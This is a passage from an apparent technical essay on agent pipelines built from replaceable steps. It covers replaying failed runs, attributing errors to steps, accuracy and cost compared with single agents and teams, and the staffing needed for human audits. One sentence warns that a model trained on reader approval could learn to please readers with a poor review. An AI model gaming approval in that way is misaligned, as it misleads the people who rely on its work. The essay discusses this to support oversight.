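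Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a copy that seems perfect can still behave differently from the original run. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored each one five times, and continued with a fixed set of actions. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

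The saved states didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original. A designer should therefore compare restored runs with the original run, not just with each other. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only the end result would have missed the problem.

Placebo reruns don't reveal this kind of error because they start from the same imperfect copy as the reruns with the new action. The comparison between them is fair, but the copied situation may differ slightly from the one that failed.

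Outside services are harder to copy. In one case Luan and colleagues describe, Wikipedia's service answered a request in the original run but rejected it during the replay with a "too many requests" error. Before the changed step, their system avoids this by returning recorded responses. After that step, the agent may make a request that has no recorded response, so it has to use the live service.

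The refund shop can restore most of what it needs for a rerun from a dated copy of its order records and a dummy payment service, but it can't recreate the customer's side of the conversation. If a rerun leads the agent to ask how the kettle broke, somebody has to answer as the customer, and that answer may change the result.

Shah notes that hosted language models can also give different answers to the same input, even with their randomness set to zero, partly because the provider processes requests in batches of varying size. A model that runs alone on the company's own computer with a fixed random seed can give exactly the same answer each time. For hosted models, the practical alternative is to rerun several times.

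When full reruns are too expensive or impossible, a designer can test a single decision. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep everything before a chosen step fixed, edit the model's input at that point, and sample its next action several times with and without the edit. This excludes random variation from later steps, but it can't establish that the final result would have changed. In the blackmail experiments, for example, handwritten sentences often changed a model's immediate plan without changing its decision much.

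### When several steps could repair the run

Many failures have no single cause. Naagarajan and Streif report that in one collection of 143 agent logs, 81% contained more than one labelled error, with an average of about four per log. Correcting one action often isn't enough to fix such runs. In *ReplayRCA*, the average repair score was 73.5 points when the only problems were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete e-mail, but 13.4 when the run had at least three kinds of error.

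In other runs, any of several corrections would work. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. A person could fix the run by making the agent read the policy or by entering the right amount later, and they score both corrections as right.

Researchers who want to identify a single step as the cause need a rule for choosing it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues blame the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, while Shah looks for the latest step at which a new decision still helps. A team may want to know both, because the earliest step is a reasonable place to start improving the agent and the latest shows how late an overseer can still intervene.

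Neither rule is certain to find where the failure began, because a correct output at one step can make up for a mistake in an earlier one. Suppose the fact step wrongly reports €50 for the kettle and the amount step copies it. Replacing the amount with €60 repairs the refund, although the amount step handled its input correctly. To find the origin, the employee has to check whether each step's output was right for its own input. Given the €50 figure, she would also have written €50 at the amount step. She would find the mistake in the fact step by comparing its output with the order record.

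## What replaceable steps cost in accuracy, time and money

To let people audit, correct and rerun single steps, a company has to keep those steps in a form that people can take over. This can lower accuracy, because the steps have to pass on outputs that people can read and the company can't freely tune them all together for the best final result. The pipeline may also need more model calls, and people have to spend time on the steps they replace.

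### Accuracy lost between steps

A model that does a whole job alone can look back at everything it has read and worked out. In a pipeline, a step has only what earlier steps passed on. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why this can't help an ideal model. Let C be everything the single model has in front of it, M a message that a step writes from C, and Y the correct answer. Then

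I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

so the message never contains more information about the answer than the material behind it. An ideal model with C could write the same message and answer from that, so it can always do at least as well.

Tran and Kiela then tested real models on questions that require combining several facts. They compared a single call with a pipeline in which a planner divided the question into steps, each step passed a written message to the next, and a final call combined the results. Both could use the same total number of thinking tokens. With 1,000 tokens or more, the single call was right about 42% of the time on average, and the pipeline 38% to 39%. Each step in the pipeline got only a share of the tokens, but raising the total to 10,000 didn't close the gap, so a shortage of thinking tokens probably doesn't explain it.

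The accuracy lost by using separate steps instead of a single call varied a lot. With 10,000 tokens, a DeepSeek model lost nine points on the harder set of questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost nothing on the easier set. The steps did clearly better than the single call when the researchers replaced 70% of the input with random tokens. Adding irrelevant sentences, which is closer to the clutter in a real company's files, narrowed the single call's lead but never reversed it.

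This experiment changed two things at once, because the steps both divided the work and hid earlier material from one another. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, separated the two. They gave models the same subtasks either in one shared history or in separate histories joined by short messages. In their theory, the benefit of the short message is

H(C | M) − βΔ.

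The first term is the amount of material the message leaves out, which might have distracted the next step. Δ is the part of that material the next step needed. β is larger for more capable models, which cope better with clutter and make better use of details. Nobody measured β directly, but 18 comparisons fitted the pattern. Short messages helped when they kept nearly everything the next step needed, especially with weaker models. The benefit shrank or became a loss when they dropped something important, especially with stronger models. A designer who moves a pipeline to a better model should therefore check the declared inputs again, because an omission that hardly mattered before may now be the main source of errors.

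*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) found a similar loss of accuracy in an older model. When the model answered each subquestion separately, its written reasoning was the most faithful, meaning it best reflected how the model reached its answer, but its answers were the least accurate. Writing the subquestions and answers in one continuous text fell in between on both measures. The study covered one model and four sets of questions. Tran and Kiela's results suggest that newer models also lose accuracy, but nobody seems to have repeated the faithfulness test on them.

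### Accuracy lost by not tuning the steps together

Training the steps separately lowered the small bird classifiers' accuracy by about four percentage points and made little difference for x-rays. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement for pipelines of language models in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They built pipelines by hand out of functions with declared inputs and outputs, many of which called a language model. Then a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeatedly rewrote the functions and the program that connected them, and kept changes that improved the final answers. Like end-to-end training, this method adjusts the steps according to the final result, but it doesn't train any model's weights.

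Average accuracy on eight tasks was 55% for the handmade pipelines and 62% when the supervising model started from them. It was 76% when the supervising model built a new pipeline from functions that another program had extracted from old runs.

These gains are probably overstated. Kumar and colleagues report each pipeline's best round, and they chose that round by its score on the same questions. On some tasks, the supervisor also abandoned the steps. In one version of a trip-planning task, accuracy rose from 21% to 100% because the supervisor wrote an ordinary program that solved the puzzle without calling a model. On the three tasks where the researchers saw no such shortcuts, including murder mysteries, the handmade pipelines averaged 62%, the rewritten ones 67%, and the best new ones 73%.

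A company that tunes each step only against that step's declared output might give up 5 to 11 points on work like this. A pipeline with replaceable steps would keep some of that gain, because a supervisor can improve a step without changing what its output means. Nobody has tested how much, since nobody tried to take over a step in the rewritten pipelines.

### Fixed workflows against free-running agents

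Replaceable steps usually run in a fixed order, whereas a free-running agent decides after each action what to do next. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on 19 tasks, using the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and the same tools. The fixed workflow was more accurate on 12 tasks and the free-running agent on seven. These are some of the results, with the cost of 100 tasks in dollars:

| Task | Workflow accuracy | Agent accuracy | Workflow cost | Agent cost |
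|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports | 75% | 32% | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Working out taxes | 50% | 15% | 1.01 | 3.49 |
| Tasks in medical records | 87% | 69% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Arranging meetings | 37% | 23% | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Retail customer service | 52% | 56% | 4.75 | 7.03 |
| Working out dates | 84% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Average of all 19 | 64% | 56% | 0.70 | 1.66 |

The workflows did best on tasks with known rules and calculations. They lost on several short puzzles and, by a small margin, on retail customer service, the task closest to the refund agent's work.

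The workflows and the agent used the same model and tools in this comparison, but the researchers spent about six weeks tuning the workflows by hand, while the agent used a default prompt. A single model call with no tools improved from 47% to 56% when people wrote a better prompt for it, a larger gain than the eight points between the workflows and the agent. Much of that improvement came from instructions that described a procedure, so describing the right steps may help more than having a program enforce them. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), an agent was also more accurate on most of 12 tasks when its instructions spelled out the files and formats to use, at about the same cost.

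Agents that choose their own steps do better than fixed workflows when nobody can predict the steps. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), the same model repaired broken research code more often as an agent than in a workflow of fixed prompts. The agent could look through the files, read an error message, change the code and run it again. It also had more information and more attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. *FDABench* (2025), a test of data analysis, likewise found that a workflow that planned first was cheap but did much worse on hard tasks.

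### One agent or several

Many companies divide work among agents with different roles instead of into small steps. In the largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same prompts and tools. The average effect of using a team was close to zero, but the effects ranged from a large gain to a large loss.

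On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised accuracy from 35% to 63%. One agent could read company filings while others followed the news or studied operations. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team lowered accuracy, from 57% to between 17% and 35%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

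Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The version published in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, presents this as a practical rule, not a universal law.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. A simulated customer talked either to a single agent or to a team with a coordinator, a database agent and a policy adviser, all running the same model. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

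Budgets explain part of the difference between the studies. Kim and colleagues matched average reasoning tokens and the maximum number of iterations, but Yang and Shi found no mention in that study of a limit on each run. Yang and Shi gave their own team of agents a strict limit of at least five times what a single agent typically used, and the team still ran out in about a third of conversations. Without a limit, the team did as well as the single agent in one of the two cases where the single agent was weak, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and still did worse in the other.

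Yang and Shi also ran a single agent that planned and reviewed each action as the team did, but in one continuous history. In one telephone test it succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary agent and 12% for the team, so the loss came from dividing the work rather than from the extra planning. But the team's coordinator never saw which fields the database tools required, and the database agent carried out only about 25% of the coordinator's orders exactly as written. Showing the coordinator the fields raised this to 72% in a very small trial. A person replacing the coordinator would have had the same problem, so these results are better evidence against hiding a step's required inputs than against dividing work into steps.

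Pipelines can do well when someone designs them for the task. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, found that automatically generated teams usually did worse than taking the most common of five answers from one model, at up to ten times the cost. They then created a task about which investor would reach a profit target first, and built a pipeline for it by hand. One call put the question into fixed fields, others extracted the prices and did the calculations for each investor, and an ordinary program chose the winner. This pipeline beat the generated teams and, for every model they report except GPT-4o, gave better value than that voting method. It surely helped that the researchers designed both the task and the pipeline. A person could fill in most of the pipeline's fields.

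### "The Bitter Lesson"

Even a well-designed pipeline may become outdated. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This helped at first, but as computers became more powerful, programs that relied on search and learning overtook theirs. A pipeline's steps also build in a designer's opinion about how to divide the work. By this argument, a team that insists on five steps will fall behind one that trains a single agent on results.

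Some recent evidence supports Sutton. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, stronger models gained less from short messages and lost more when something was missing. Kumar and colleagues' automatically designed pipelines outperformed the ones people made, but they were still pipelines, so learning can improve a structure as well as replace it.

Sutton's examples also have clear scores, such as who won the game. Nobody can say for years, if ever, whether someone was right to take iron supplements after reading a literature review. Training on results would need a substitute score, such as whether readers liked the answer, and a model can learn to please readers with a poor review. Instead, people can judge whether each study was randomised and whether the summary is accurate. Refunds are also hard to score, because customers complain when a refund is too low but rarely when it is too high.

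Companies also choose predefined workflows because they value reliability, and 16 of the 20 case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* used them. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reports a similar preference and advises firms to use the least autonomy that does the job reliably. This reply is weaker because it shows only how far companies trusted the models they had, and they may give later models more freedom.

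A designer can accept much of Sutton's argument and still keep some steps replaceable. The argument is strongest against prescribing how a model reasons within a step. For example, a pipeline can require a sum in euros before a payment and still let the model work out that sum by any method.

### The price of extra model calls

Dividing work among agents usually costs more. Yang and Shi's teams cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much per conversation as a single agent, including the cost of the simulated customer. Fixed steps can be cheaper because each model call has less input and no call is needed to choose the next step. At Kumar and colleagues' prices for retail customer service, 10,000 conversations a month would cost $475 with the fixed workflow and $703 with the free-running agent.

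Declared inputs and outputs also make it easier to replace a model with ordinary code. Kumar and colleagues did this for 12 functions across seven of 13 pipelines. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes an organisation whose costs fell by more than 70% while its volume doubled, as it gradually turned its agents' recurring behaviour into fixed workflows. This was not a controlled comparison, so other changes may have contributed. In a test on one healthcare website, *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) found that a conventional script was as reliable as an agent and cost 3 cents per report instead of 19. A script would be less suitable for a website whose layout often changes.

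Checking the steps also requires extra calls. If the refund shop audits 250 steps a month and reruns the later steps ten times for each, with half of those as placebo reruns, it uses at most as much computation as 2,500 complete refunds, or about $120 at the workflow's price.

### What people's time costs

People cost far more. With 10,000 refunds a month and five steps each, the shop's pipeline carries out 50,000 steps. Suppose a person takes four minutes per step, an hour of work costs €30, and a full-time employee has 140 working hours a month:

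| Share of steps people do | Steps | Hours | Full-time employees | Monthly cost | Cost per refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 17 | 0.1 | €500 | €0.05 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 167 | 1.2 | €5,000 | €0.50 |
| All | 50,000 | 3,333 | 24 | €100,000 | €10 |

The cost in the last row is probably higher than it would be with no agent at all, because one employee handling a whole refund would read the customer's message only once.

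At 0.5%, the shop can do 50 random audits of each step every month. If a step is wrong 2% of the time, three months of these audits have a 95% chance of including at least one error. At 5%, the shop can do 500 audits of each step a month, and a month without errors would suggest an error rate below 0.6%.

The shop also has to pay for testing. Trying 100 swaps at each of the five steps takes people about 33 hours and costs about €1,000, not including the time to check their answers. The shop can reuse many of those answers when it changes the model, but not when it changes what a step receives.

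#### Delay

People can audit a refund after the customer has the money, but if a person does a step during a live refund, the customer has to wait. Each refund has five steps, so if people do a random 5% of steps live, they delay about 23% of refunds (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23).

The wait can be much longer than four minutes. If requests arrive at random, λ per hour, and one employee can finish μ per hour, a standard formula gives the average time until a step is done, in hours:

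1 / (μ − λ).

The formula assumes many short steps and a few long ones. An employee who averages four minutes a step can do 15 an hour. If 12 steps arrive each hour, each takes 20 minutes on average, including the wait. The 2,500 steps in the table, spread over 168 opening hours, arrive at a rate of 14.9 an hour. With only one person at the shop's desk, the average time then rises to more than eight hours.

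With two people it falls to just over five minutes. Each person is then free half the time, and the shop can use that time for audits because an audit can be interrupted whenever a live step arrives.

*Measuring Agents in Production* reports that teams already limit how many steps their agents take, partly to avoid delay. A voice agent can't wait even five minutes, so a person has to take over the whole call or correct the result later.

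#### Keeping people able to do the work

A step isn't replaceable if everyone who could do it has left or forgotten how. If the shop shares 250 steps a month among ten employees, each does about five of each kind, which is probably too few to remember unusual rules. Two people would each do 25 of each kind, but the shop would have no one in practice when both are on holiday.

People also need practice on ordinary cases. If the pipeline hands over only the difficult ones, a new employee never learns what a normal refund looks like and may not notice when a fact is missing. Random audits give people this practice without delaying any customers. The shop can also include old cases with known answers to check whether its employees are getting worse. Nobody seems to have measured yet how quickly people lose these skills in agent pipelines, so a company has to collect its own data.

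### Which steps to keep replaceable

A company that can't keep every step replaceable should start with the ones it can't undo. Yang and Shi cite an analysis of customer-service agents in which each mistake in an action that changed the database cut the odds of success by more than 90%. One such mistake would lower an 80% chance of success to less than 29%. Lookup mistakes mattered little, since the agent could look again.

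The shop also has to consider how much money a mistake would lose and whether people make fewer of them. If the machine is wrong with probability p and a person with probability h, a mistake costs L, and the person's time costs c, then having her do the step is worthwhile when

(p − h)L > c.

Four minutes of an employee's time cost €2. If the machine gets 2% of amounts wrong and she gets 0.5% wrong, she should compute the amount when a mistake would cost more than about €133. She should let the machine compute it for a €60 kettle, but do it herself for a €600 coffee maker if a mistake could lose the full €600. If she makes as many mistakes as the machine, having her do the step live wastes money, however expensive the item, although her answers may still be useful in an audit.

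The values of p and h depend on the kind of case. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) proposes using records of past work to decide where a machine can act alone. Suitable situations have many earlier examples, a predictable next action and a low cost of oversight. A refund under an unusual policy would have few earlier examples, so the shop should send it to a person even if the machine's average error rate is low.

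If the shop could keep only one boundary, it should be the one just before the payment. A single agent could find the policy, read the messages and work out the amount in any sequence, then pass on only the order number and the amount. An employee could do the same work in perhaps ten minutes and fill in the same two fields. However, the shop could no longer tell from the outputs alone whether a wrong amount came from the policy or from the facts of the order. If wrong amounts became common, it could add a second boundary after the step that establishes those facts.
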